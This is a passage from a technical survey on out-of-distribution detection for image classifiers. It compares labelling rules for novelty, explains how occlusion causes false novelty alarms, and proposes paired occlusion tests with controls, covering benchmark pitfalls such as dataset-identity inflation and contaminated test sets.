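Under the first rule, an input counts as new only if it belongs to a new class. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed this rule in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* because the usual tests either left out covariate-shifted images of known classes or treated them as out-of-distribution, which conflicts with the aim of training a model that generalises. In one of their benchmarks, the training data are chest X-rays from a single source, and the detector has to accept chest X-rays from other hospitals but flag bone X-rays and CT scans.

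Zhang and colleagues adopted this rule in OpenOOD v1.5, where a blurry dog should still be recognised as a dog. They argue that a person labelling pictures as dog or car would not mark an odd-looking dog as unknown, and that a system that withholds its answer whenever the detector raises an alarm loses correct answers on such dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that engineers deliberately design networks so that their predictions do not change under many covariate shifts. Using those predictions to detect covariate shift works against the design.

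Under the second rule, any noticeable change in appearance counts as new. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They counted photographs with ink as out-of-distribution, even though the lesions were of known kinds. They chose this rule because such marks make the classifier less accurate in practice and are not noted in the medical records attached to the image. They then tested how the colour of the ink affects detection.

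Whether an input counts as new can depend on the list of classes. In industrial tests, a classifier of metal nuts had four classes: no defect, bent, flipped and scratched. Ink on a nut was therefore a new defect, and so a semantic shift, although ink on skin was only a covariate shift.

The case for the second rule is strongest when the builder wants to monitor the camera as well as the objects. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) point out that in some specialised imaging systems a change in appearance can mean the equipment is failing, and that classifiers often misclassify such images without warning.

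A drawback is that someone has to decide how large a change must be to count as marked. Anthony and colleagues say that no absolute boundary can be drawn in advance, because drawing one would already require a perfect detector. That is a fair point about degrees of change, but people can apply a list of classes without a detector, except in unclear cases like the cat.

The second rule also depends on what happened to vary in the training set. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) illustrates this with simple shapes. A pentagon at a new angle is out-of-distribution for one training set, but a pentagon is in-distribution for another set in which the shapes vary. By the same reasoning, a half-hidden dog is new if every training dog was in full view, but not if many of them stood behind fences.

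The third rule is based on expected failure. As *ImageNet-OOD* describes it, the detector should accept known objects that the classifier names correctly and flag everything else, including all novel objects, since any answer the classifier gives for them is wrong. The argument for this rule is that the damage usually comes from wrong answers. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and defines it by whether one can rely on the model's prediction.

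Viviers and colleagues object that a rule based on failure gives every model its own criteria for rejecting data. This is a serious problem for measuring false novelty. If a builder replaces the classifier with one that fails on every half-hidden dog, flagging those dogs no longer counts as an error, so the false alarms on them disappear even though the detector has not improved.

The rules also favour different methods. On *ImageNet-OOD*, the maximum logit performs slightly better than the softmax score under the first rule but worse under the third. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) found that feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, were typically better than confidence scores at detecting rulers and annotations in medical images but worse at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

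### Six hard cases

The verdicts in this table follow from the definitions of the three rules, not from a published benchmark. "Accept" means that an alarm would be false.

| Case | New class only | Any marked change | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known object, 30% hidden | Accept | Flag, unless training included similar occlusion | Accept if the classifier is right |
| Known object, 95% hidden | Accept | Flag | Flag, unless the classifier guesses right |
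| Known object behind an unfamiliar occluder | Accept | Flag | Accept if the classifier is right |
| Known object cut by the image border | Accept | Flag, unless training included similar crops | Accept if the classifier is right |
| Three-legged dog in full view | Accept | Flag, if such dogs were absent from training | Accept if the classifier is right |
| Partly hidden novel object | Flag | Flag | Flag |

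For a known object behind an unfamiliar occluder, the first rule works only if the label belongs to one object rather than the whole picture. If a dog stands behind a hoverboard, the dog is known and the hoverboard is new. A detector that scores the whole picture might be right to flag it, but one that scores the box around the dog should accept it. A test set must therefore record which object each known-or-new judgment refers to.

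The table includes the three-legged dog because its fourth leg is missing rather than hidden. A leg feature may be as weak as it would be if a fence hid the leg, but another picture will not reveal it. The dog is known as long as the classes are kinds of animal. If the classes were types of injury, a missing leg could be a new class, just as ink on a metal nut was a new defect.

Under the first rule, a dog that is 95% hidden counts as known and a novel animal that is 95% hidden counts as new, even though the two pictures could be identical. OpenOOD v1.5 defines its distributions over pairs of images and labels, so by its definition the novel animal is out-of-distribution whatever its picture looks like. But the detector receives only the picture. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that no test can avoid errors when the same image can come from either a known or a novel class.

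Suppose that 10% of known objects and 10% of novel ones are so well hidden that no detector can tell their pictures apart. If a detector flags a fraction f of these pictures as novel, its false-alarm rate is at least 0.1f and its missed-novelty rate is at least 0.1(1 − f). The two rates therefore add up to at least 10%, whatever the value of f.

### When a false alarm does no harm

One could argue that a false alarm does no harm for the dog that is 95% hidden. No one could name the animal from the picture, so the system should abstain, and an alarm makes it abstain. *ImageNet-OOD* justifies the third rule in a similar way, arguing that a detector should not be penalized for rejecting a shifted picture that the classifier would have got wrong.

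This argument is sound if the object really is unrecognisable and the system does nothing after an alarm except abstain. It doesn't justify flagging the 10 dogs in the opening example that the classifier named correctly. Builders also often want a novelty detector for more than abstention. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note that one purpose of detecting new classes is to collect data and teach the system more classes.

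Suppose a camera photographs 300 unrecognisable known objects and 10 novel ones each day, and a person looking for new classes reviews every alarm. If the detector flags all 310, the reviewer has to open an average of 31 pictures for each novel object. Some pictures of known objects, such as dogs and fences, may then enter the training data as examples of something new.

Training a classifier to treat half-hidden dogs as outliers could make it worse. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a chosen set of outlier images. When they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 this way, its accuracy on covariate-shifted pictures of known classes fell by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. Their outliers came from other classes. Using half-hidden dogs as outliers would probably make the network even worse at recognizing them, since the training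 would target those pictures directly.

### Separating "cannot tell" from "new"

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer separates two reasons for declining, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as declining where the correct label is unclear, and novelty rejection as declining where there was little or no training data. A dog behind a fence can qualify for both, because its label is unclear and the training set may have contained few fences.

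Familiarity scores tend to conflate uncertainty about which known label is right with uncertainty about whether the input belongs to a known class at all. Li and colleagues distinguish the two and argue that scores based on logits use the first as a stand-in for the second. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Although these pictures came from the same source as the training data, classifiers were much less certain about them than about other known pictures, and logit-based scores separated them poorly from pictures of novel classes.

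*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) separates the fairly easy task of detecting poor-quality or non-dermatology images from the harder one of detecting skin conditions missing from the training data. These cases call for different responses, because a clinic could retake a blurred photograph, but a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar condition needs a specialist.

A detector for partly visible objects should therefore have three outputs. "Known" means the visible part is enough to place the object in a known class. "New" means the visible part is enough to rule out every known class. The system can then save the picture as a possible example of a new class. "Not enough visible" means the picture supports neither conclusion. The system should then move the camera, wait for more of the object to come into view, or ask a person.

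An expected-loss calculation shows when the third output is worth using. Let q be the probability, given the picture, that the object is novel. Suppose the loss is 40 for a missed novelty, 10 for a false alarm, and 2 for another look, which always settles the question. Accepting the object then has an expected loss of 40q, and flagging it has an expected loss of 10(1 − q). Another look has the lowest expected loss when q is between 0.05 and 0.8. In the earlier example, nine half-hidden dogs had the same feature vector for every unknown animal that had it, so q is 0.1. The expected loss is 4 for accepting and 9 for flagging, compared with 2 for another look, so the system should look again.

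The calculation requires an actual probability, and a familiarity score isn't one. It also assumes that another look will add information. A clear picture of a strange animal may leave q at 0.5, but a second picture is unlikely to help if nothing was hidden in the first. The detector therefore has to estimate how much is hidden as well as how novel the input is.

To label a test set, people can look at each picture alongside the list of known classes and judge whether enough is visible to tell if the object belongs to one of them. A fixed visible fraction would be easier to apply but less accurate, since a small patch of stripes may identify a zebra, while half a violin could belong to a viola. Human labelers will usually mark the dog that is 30% hidden as known and the one that is 95% hidden as "not enough visible". The three-legged dog is known. A partly hidden novel object counts as new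 only if the visible part rules out the known classes.

The first labelling rule still determines whether an input is "known" or "new", because the second would make most alarms on half-hidden dogs correct by definition, and the third would give different labels for different classifiers. But a detector could avoid every false alarm by always answering "not enough visible", so test results must also include how often it gives that answer for objects people can recognise.

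## Building a test for false alarms caused by hidden features

If a detector flags 30% of the dogs behind a fence, the hidden muzzles and legs may explain only some of the alarms. The detector would flag some of those dogs even in full view, and the fence itself may look unfamiliar. A test builder can separate these causes by scoring each photograph twice, once unaltered and once with a measured part of the object hidden.

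### The paired procedure

The builder sets the threshold on held-out images of known classes, as before, but uses only clear photographs and keeps them out of the test. The threshold must then stay fixed, because resetting it after adding half-hidden objects would hide the false alarms the test is meant to count.

The test itself needs a fresh set of known objects in full view, each with a mask that marks the object's pixels. Ho, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Tool*, show how to control the amount hidden. They pasted surgical instruments over polyps in colonoscopy images, to test models that outline the polyps, and computed the hidden share:

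r = |M ∩ O| / |M|

M is the set of pixels belonging to the object, O is the set of pixels the occluder covers, and |·| is the number of pixels in a set. The visible fraction of the object is 1 − r. If a dog takes up 10,000 pixels and a fence slat covers 4,000 of them, r is 0.4 and the visible fraction is 0.6. Any part of the slat that lies beside the dog doesn't affect r. Their program chooses a range for r, such as 0.2–0.4, places a randomly scaled and rotated instrument near the centre of the polyp, and keeps the picture only if r falls in that range. Otherwise it tries again, up to a limit of 50 attempts.

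Such a program probably doesn't fail on a random selection of photographs, since a large object needs a large occluder. It is safer to keep only the photographs that have a copy at every level of occlusion. Otherwise, a difference in results between 20% and 60% hidden may only reflect different photographs.

The detector then scores all the copies. If x is the clear photograph and xᵣ the copy with a share r of the object hidden, the paired drop in the familiarity score s is:

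Dᵣ = s(x) − s(xᵣ)

For each visible fraction, the builder reports both the false-alarm rate and the distribution of score drops, because either can mislead alone. With the threshold at 3.4, a dog image whose score drops by 2.5, from 6 to 3.5, still passes, while one whose score drops by only 0.3, from 3.6 to 3.3, raises a false alarm. A detector can therefore have a low false-alarm rate with 40% hidden and still be close to raising false alarms on most images.

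If a system scores a box around each object, the tester also has to choose how to draw the box. Ho and colleagues drew their boxes from the polyp's full outline, including the hidden part, and enlarged them by 5% on each side. An object detector in use doesn't have the full outline and may draw a smaller box around the visible part. Using the same box for both copies isolates the effect of hiding part of the object, and another run with the system's own boxes shows what the changed crop adds.

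### Ways of hiding part of an object

Every way of hiding an object also changes the picture in some other respect.

| Method | What the detector loses | What the method adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blur over the object | Texture and fine detail, but not the outline | Softness that resembles a focusing fault |
| Grey or black patch | Everything under the patch | A flat shape with sharp edges |
| Dropped tokens (transformers only) | Everything in the dropped squares | Nothing visible, but no camera produces such an input |
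| Pasted real occluder | Everything under the occluder | A second object, often with the wrong lighting |
| Natural occlusion | Everything behind the occluder | Nothing artificial, but usually no clear copy for comparison |
| Border crop | Everything beyond the border | A shift in position, and a change of scale if the crop is enlarged |

Dietterich and Guyer used blur, which suited their purpose of finding the features that depend on an object. As a simulation of a fence, blur is probably too mild because it preserves the object's outline, and too harsh because it degrades the whole object at once.

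A flat patch can dominate the prediction even though it seems neutral, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. When they did this to a picture of a flatworm, a ResNet-50 gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", whether they blacked out the most important regions, the least important or a random selection. When they blacked out a random half of every image, predictions across the data set shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this effect missingness bias.

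In a novelty test, missingness bias could raise or lower the number of false alarms. Black squares may weaken features unrelated to the hidden part, which adds false alarms. They may also raise the logit for "crossword puzzle" enough to keep the maximum logit high, which conceals the loss of the flatworm's features. The builder should therefore record the top class along with the score.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they split an image into squares and process each one as a separate token, which can be deleted without putting anything in its place. When Jain and colleagues deleted tokens, the transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) relies on the same property and gives examples of masked images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies but a transformer with deleted tokens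 classifies correctly. Token deletion is useful for diagnosis because it shows how far the score falls from missing information alone.

Real occluders distract a network as well as hiding information from it. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) separated the two effects using photographs of 196 kinds of car, partly covered by irregular generated masks filled with plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. A given mask hides the same pixels whatever fills it, so any difference in accuracy comes from the filling. Vegetation and rubble reduced accuracy more than smoke or grey did, and the network's attention maps often shifted from the car to the occluder. *OASIC* measured classification accuracy, but the same design can be used with familiarity scores. The number of extra alarms with rubble, compared with grey under the same mask, estimates the effect of distraction, although grey has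 a bias of its own.

The layout of the hidden area matters too. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) fills every hidden area with the same grey and varies only the pattern. A vertical edge sliding across the image and a set of six upright bars each hide large connected regions, while rain streaks, snow dots and randomly chosen grid cells hide scattered areas. An edge that covers 40% of a dog can hide the whole head, whereas dots covering the same share leave some of every part visible, so the ear and muzzle features may both remain detectable.

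Border crops test truncation, where the image border cuts off part of the object. Cropping a photograph of a dog and enlarging the result to the network's input size also makes the dog bigger. To keep the dog the same size, the builder can cut every copy from a larger photograph with a window of fixed size. The first copy shows the whole dog. For the second, the builder moves the window until the border cuts off part of the dog. For the third, the builder moves the window but keeps the dog whole, which shows the effect of the shift without truncation.

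Natural occlusion is the most realistic kind and the hardest to measure. Ho and colleagues point out that nobody knows how far the tissue extends behind the instrument in real surgical recordings, so they accept pasted tools that lack realistic reflections and tissue deformation. A fixed camera can sometimes supply natural pairs, such as images of a parked car before and after someone leaves a bin in front of it. Without pairs, natural images can still show whether the false-alarm rate from the synthetic test is roughly right.

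### Graded test sets

Several existing sets already provide pictures, or recipes for making them, at known levels of occlusion.

| Set | Occluders | Levels | Share of | Task it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OccludedPASCAL3D+ | Pasted objects | 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% | Object | Estimating orientation |
| Ho and colleagues (2026) | Surgical tools, or rectangles cut out | 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60% | Object | Outlining polyps |
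| Gijzen and colleagues (2026) | Grey, smoke, vegetation, rubble | Up to 90% | Image | Naming car models |
| *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) | Grey edges, bars, streaks, dots, cells | 0–100% in steps of 5% | Image | Naming vehicles |

None of these tasks is novelty detection, so the builder has to add the detector and the novel classes. The "Share of" column shows whether each level is a percentage of the whole image or of the object. If a car fills half the image, a mask over 40% of the image could hide 80% of the car or none of it. The builder therefore needs to convert whole-image levels to r before comparing them with object levels.

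OccludedPASCAL3D+ is the dataset most ready to use for this test. It adds occluders to PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs of 12 kinds of rigid object. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment on PASCAL VOC, five of the 12 (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, dining table and train) were known classes and six (bottle, bus, car, motorbike, sofa and television) were novel, so anyone building the test could reuse their split.

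*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2026) used the set to test a network that estimates which way an object faces. The network came within 30 degrees of the right orientation for 79.8% of the original images, and for 79.5%, 75.4% and 63.0% at the three levels of occlusion. In a second test, a single black rectangle covered part of the box around the object. Accuracy was 74.8% with 40% of the box covered, 44.0% with 70% and 20.4% with 80%.

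The same network scored 63.0% with 60–80% of the object hidden behind pasted occluders and 44.0% with 70% of its box behind a black rectangle. The gap may come from the occluder's shape and appearance or from the different ways of measuring how much is hidden. A statement such as "the detector tolerates 70% occlusion" therefore means little unless it specifies the type of occluder and how occlusion was measured.

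Riaz and Smeaton (2025), in *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation*, describe a way to occlude objects in photographs that have no masks. Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a text description, draws a box around the object, and Segment Anything turns the box into an outline. Riaz and Smeaton lay a grid of squares over the picture, at nominal levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, and keep only the squares that fall on the object. They used this method to produce occluded versions of three data sets, one with 119,202 test images. The nominal level describes the grid pattern, so r must still be calculated from the overlap in each picture. Someone should also check a sample of the outlines, because a mask that misses a dog's legs makes every visible fraction calculated from it wrong.

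### Controls for the patch and the occluder

A patch can change a prediction wherever it lies, so each photograph needs a copy with a patch over the background. This patch should have the same shape, size and filling as the one on the object. If the detector raises an alarm on this copy but not on the clear photograph, the patch itself caused the alarm.

The control patch should not touch the object. Riaz and Smeaton also placed grids just outside the object, within the box around it. In one comparison, they report that performance dropped 68% with these grids and 22% with grids on the object. They attribute this to disruption of the object's shape. A control patch that runs along a dog's back could likewise disrupt its outline and make the effect of hiding the dog look too small. Photographs with no free background have to be excluded from the whole test, not just the control.

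The test should hide parts of novel objects as well as known ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), which used CIFAR-10 as the known classes, found that novel images were harder to detect when they were shrunk to fit than when they were cropped. The paper's explanation is that shrunk images kept more familiar features, while cropping broke up the overall structure. If a benchmark crops only its novel images, part of its detection rate comes from the cropping. Similarly, a detector trained on data where fences appear only in front of known objects can learn that a fence means "known".

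However, hiding known and novel objects equally can conceal the failure if the builder reports only the AUROC between the two hidden groups. Suppose clear known objects score 6, clear novel objects score 4, and the detector raises an alarm for any score below a threshold of 5. If a fence in front of an object lowers its score by 2, hidden known objects score 4 and hidden novel ones score 2. The AUROC between the hidden groups is still 1, but every hidden known object raises a false alarm. The failure is visible in the false-alarm rate at the fixed threshold. It is also visible in the AUROC of hidden known objects against clear novel ones, which falls to 0.5 because both groups score 4.

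The result should also hold for more than one kind of occluder. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes occluders that vary in shape, size, colour and position, and distinguishes a single flat colour from a mixture. In one of its examples, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels made a network classify a 70 km/h speed-limit sign as 30 km/h. Testing several kinds of occluder can be essential if the network was trained on masked images. When Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet with half the squares in each image blacked out, masking changed its predictions much less. A detector built on such a network might pass a test with flat patches and still raise false alarms when foliage hides part of an object.

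The occluder's position needs particular care because an average over random positions can hide one that causes a false alarm, such as a slat across the muzzle. Guo and colleagues call a network robust on an image only if its label stays the same for every position of the occluder, including positions between pixels, and they use a solver to prove or refute this. Their definition can be adapted to novelty detection by requiring that no position raise an alarm. Their experiments used only small, fully connected networks. For a large network, the practical substitute is to slide the occluder over a grid of positions and report each image's worst score beside its average, which can find failures but cannot rule them out.

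### Recognising the data set instead of the novelty

Many benchmarks take their known images from one data set and their novel images from another. The data sets may differ in sharpness, framing or typical background, so a detector can separate them without responding to novelty. The risk is greatest for detectors tuned on examples of novel images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the reported gain from such tuning disappears when the novel images come from another source.

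Lee and Kang split the known images and each novel data set into halves. In the usual protocol, they fit a detector's settings on one half of a novel data set, such as photographs of textures, and test it on the other half. This guards against memorising individual images, but the detector can still learn what the textures data set looks like in general. In the hold-out protocol, they fit the settings on the other novel data sets and use textures only in the test. Both protocols use the same test images. Lee and Kang call the difference in AUROC between the protocols, averaged over the novel data sets, the inflation.

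The ImageNet experiments covered 11 published networks and five novel data sets. The CIFAR-100 experiments covered six network designs, each trained three times, and six novel data sets. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The first three detectors use the distances between an image's feature vector and the class means, and the last uses the feature vector itself.

| What the detector fits on novel images | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
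|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, chosen on a separate validation set | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| Weights for 13 summaries of the distances | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for the whole feature vector | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Fitting with the whole feature vector raised the reported AUROC on ImageNet by 9.78 points over the detector with no fitting, but raised it by only 2.52 points on unseen data sets. On CIFAR-100, the reported AUROC rose by 13.67 points while the AUROC on unseen data sets fell by 6.14, so fitting made the detector worse on novel images from new sources.

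The number of fitted weights doesn't explain this. Lee and Kang gave two detectors the same list of distances from an image to every class mean. One got the list in class order and the other got it sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. The inflation on ImageNet was 8.33 points with the class-order list and 3.11 with the sorted one, and it was larger with the class-order list on all 11 networks. A detector fitted to distances in class order can learn that one data set's images tend to lie near particular classes, which doesn't help it with another data set.

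For a linear score they also derive the gap directly. Let Δ be the displacement of a novel data set's average feature vector from the known average, and θ the angle between Δ and the combined displacement of the other novel data sets, both measured relative to the normal spread of the features. The loss of separation under the hold-out protocol is then:

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

If all novel data sets lie in the same direction from the known images, cos θ is 1 and nothing is lost. Across 274 combinations of network and input, this prediction had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps. The formula assumes that known and novel images have the same spread, and the experiments cover only two benchmarks and two fitting methods.

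A detector that fits nothing on novel images, such as the plain maximum logit, has no inflation in this sense, but it can still gain or lose from differences between sources. Drawing the known and novel objects from one collection, as Dietterich and Guyer did with PASCAL VOC, avoids this. *SAM3-O2D2* goes further in one test by running an object detector trained on PASCAL VOC on the COCO validation photographs, where known and novel objects can appear in the same picture, with the same camera, lighting and compression. A predicted box enters the test only if its overlap with an annotated object's box is more than 30% of the area the two boxes cover together.

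The builder of a detector that trains on occluded images can also test it with Lee and Kang's hold-out protocol, holding out kinds of occluder instead of data sets. For example, the builder can fit the detector on images occluded by fences and rubble, then test it on images occluded by foliage.

### Known objects in "novel" test sets

Another fault is that some test images labeled as novel contain known objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual "novel" test sets for ImageNet and looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Excluding unclear cases, they found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. Only OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of iNaturalist plants (2.5%) were nearly clean.

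Some of these errors come from overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from pictures in which a known object is incidental. One example shows a flying fox, a novel class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the picture, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the oranges, predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was scored as having detected novelty.

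This bias is especially harmful in a study of hidden features, because many incidental objects are small, distant or partly covered. If a detector fails to recognise half an orange behind a leaf and raises a false novelty alarm, the alarm is scored as correct. With Species as the novel set, more than 85% of the images that a strong detector accepted as familiar did contain a known object, although they were labelled as novel. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed contaminated images, the share of supposedly novel images that detectors accepted fell by more than half in some cases. It fell further for the Mahalanobis score than for the softmax score, so contamination can distort comparisons between methods.

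Lee and Kang's ImageNet tests include SSB-hard and Textures, so this problem probably affects their absolute AUROCs. It should affect the inflation less, since both protocols use the same test images.

To build NINCO, a clean test set, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 5,879 images in 64 novel classes one by one. Beside each picture they displayed a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of which ImageNet classes to look for. They removed a picture if it showed any part of a known object, if they could not tell whether it did, or if it did not show the novel object. A builder can use the same procedure with a different list of known classes, but should repeat it after adding occluders, because a pasted bush or bin may belong to a known class. A test that scores whole pictures would then count a correct acceptance as a missed novelty.

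### A worked example with 400 images

Suppose the test has 400 photographs of known objects. At the fixed threshold, the detector flags 20 of them (5%) with nothing covered, 120 (30%) with a patch covering 40% of the object, and 28 (7%) with a patch of equal area covering only background. Covering the object raises the rate by 25 percentage points. The patch alone probably accounts for 2 of those points, the increase seen when it covers only background, which leaves 23 for the hidden part of the object.

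Because the same photographs appear in both conditions, the confidence interval depends on how often the two results disagree. An invented breakdown of the 400 photographs might look like this:

| | Flagged with background hidden | Not flagged with background hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with object hidden | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Not flagged with object hidden | 8 | 272 | 280 |
| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

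Let b be the 100 photographs that raise an alarm only with the object hidden, c the 8 that do so only with the background hidden, and n the 400 in total. The difference is (b − c)/n = 92/400, or 23 points. Its standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(108 − 21.16) / 400 ≈ 0.0233

The approximate 95% confidence interval is 23 ± 4.6 points (1.96 standard errors either side), or about 18 to 28. With 100 photographs in the same proportions, it would be about 14 to 32. This wider interval is a reason to copy every photograph at every level rather than divide the photographs among the levels. If several photographs show the same animal, they are not independent, and the calculation should treat each animal as one unit.

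The interval accounts only for chance in which photographs were chosen. The subtraction also assumes that the patch has the same side effect on the object as on the background, but a piece of rubble over a dog's face may well have a larger side effect than one on the grass. Repeating the test with the patch filled in other ways shows how much the 23 points depend on that assumption.

### How many alarms are real

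An operator can't work out from the false-alarm rate alone how likely an alarm is to be right, because that also depends on how rare novel objects are. Suppose the same detector receives 1,000 inputs in use, 10 of them novel, and catches 8 of those.

| Input | Number | Share flagged | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel object | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Known object, partly hidden | 300 | 30% | 90 |
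| Known object, clear | 690 | 5% | 34.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 132.5 |

Only 8 of about 132 alarms (6%) are real, and partly hidden known objects cause 68% of all alarms. If the detector flagged these objects at the same 5% rate as clearly visible ones, the share of real alarms would rise to 14%. False alarms would still outnumber real ones because novel objects are rare.

The result is very different on a benchmark with equal numbers of known and novel images. With 500 novel objects, 150 known objects with hidden features and 350 clear known objects, the same three rates give 462.5 alarms, of which 400, or 86%, are real. AUROC would not show this difference, because it does not depend on how common novel objects are. A test report should therefore give the three rates separately, so that operators can apply them to their own mix of inputs.

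The rates also need to be measured on enough images. If the 80% detection rate came only from those 10 novel objects, its 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) would run from 49% to 94%. The share of alarms that are real could then be anywhere from about 4% to 7%, even if the other two rates were known exactly. Since novel objects are rare in use, the builder has to measure the detection rate on a larger collection of them and estimate their frequency separately.

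## What published tests have found

Few published tests hide part of an object and then count how often a detector flags it as new. Recent occlusion studies, such as those of military vehicles and of cars behind rubble, have mostly measured classification accuracy. Accuracy doesn't show how often false alarms occur, because a classifier can identify an object correctly even when its maximum logit falls below the threshold. The evidence on false alarms comes from one fairly direct test, which used blur, and from tests that changed images of known classes in other ways.

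### Blurring the known objects

Dietterich and Guyer tested their prediction about occlusion on the PASCAL VOC detector, which scored images by maximum logit. They first compared clear known objects with clear novel ones. They then replaced the clear known objects with the blurred copies and left the novel objects unchanged.

| Known objects | Novel objects | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
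| Clear | Clear | 0.671 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Blurred | Clear | 0.540 | 0.509–0.571 |

The intervals are well apart, so the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain the drop. After blurring, the detector was close to chance.

An AUROC can be roughly converted to a false-alarm rate if the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. Then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The gap is 0.63 for clear known objects and 0.14 for blurred ones, so blurring lowered the average known score by about half a standard deviation. The table shows what that would mean at two thresholds, with figures calculated from the bell-curve assumption rather than measured.

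| Threshold chosen to flag | Novel objects flagged | Clear known objects flagged | Blurred known objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of clear known objects | 15% | 5% | 12% |
| 75% of novel objects | 75% | 52% | 70% |

Dietterich and Guyer likewise concluded that, depending on the threshold, such a detector would either miss most novel objects or raise very many false alarms. But the table also shows that the detector was weak before any blurring. A threshold that catches three quarters of the novel objects would also flag about half of the unblurred known ones. The test shows that losing object detail can cause false novelty alarms, but not how much it would affect a good detector.

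Dietterich and Guyer acknowledge that the manipulation was also extreme. They did not blur the novel objects, so the result does not show whether a half-hidden novel object would still score below a half-hidden known one.

There was no control with only the background blurred, so the blur itself may have caused some of the drop. An experiment in *ImageNet-OOD* makes this more plausible. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky applied seven common detection scores to five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so its AUROC should be about 0.5 for any set of images, and it was about 0.5 for photographs of novel classes. But the scores tended to mark heavily blurred photographs as out-of-distribution and heavily noisy ones as familiar. Blur can evidently lower a score before a network has learned any familiar feature. They blurred the whole image, so the effect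 may be smaller when only the object is blurred.

### Known classes from other sources

A larger group of tests, called full-spectrum tests, measures whether a detector accepts known classes when the images look different. These tests follow the first labelling rule. They add covariate-shifted images of known classes to the set the detector should accept and leave the novel images unchanged.

In one such test, Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a small network on MNIST, which contains white handwritten digits on black. The known test images were 10,000 MNIST digits, 9,298 handwritten digits from another set (USPS) and 26,032 photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The novel images included letters in many typefaces (notMNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). The table gives AUROC in per cent for the softmax score and for ODIN, which slightly perturbs the image and then computes a temperature-scaled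 softmax score.

| Score | Novel images | Known: MNIST only | Known: MNIST, USPS and SVHN | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | notMNIST | 88.77 | 32.54 | 56.23 |
| Maximum softmax probability | FashionMNIST | 99.44 | 39.71 | 59.73 |
| ODIN | notMNIST | 89.85 | 29.04 | 60.81 |
| ODIN | FashionMNIST | 99.70 | 38.51 | 61.19 |

The drops for the energy and Mahalanobis scores are less certain, because the paper's two results tables list the scores in different orders and one table may have the labels swapped. With the shifted digits included, the AUROC against notMNIST was 25.49% for energy and 79.10% for Mahalanobis. Without them, it was 88.44% for one score and 99.67% for the other. Under either labelling, energy fell by at least 62.9 points and Mahalanobis by at most 20.6.

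These averages still include the ordinary MNIST digits, which make up 22% of the known test images. If the ordinary digits kept their softmax AUROC of 88.77% against notMNIST, the AUROC for the shifted digits must have been about 17% to bring the average down to 32.54%. At 17%, a letter scored as more familiar than a shifted digit in roughly five pairs out of six. The letters have much the same plain background as MNIST, unlike photographed house numbers.

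Yang, Zhou and Liu also show how the usual test hid this problem. They built a score from the mean and spread of the activations in the network's first layer, which reflect an image's style but very little of its content. When MNIST was the only known data set, this score reached an AUROC of at least 99.79% on all six novel data sets, so a detector could do almost perfectly on the standard digit benchmark without recognising digits.

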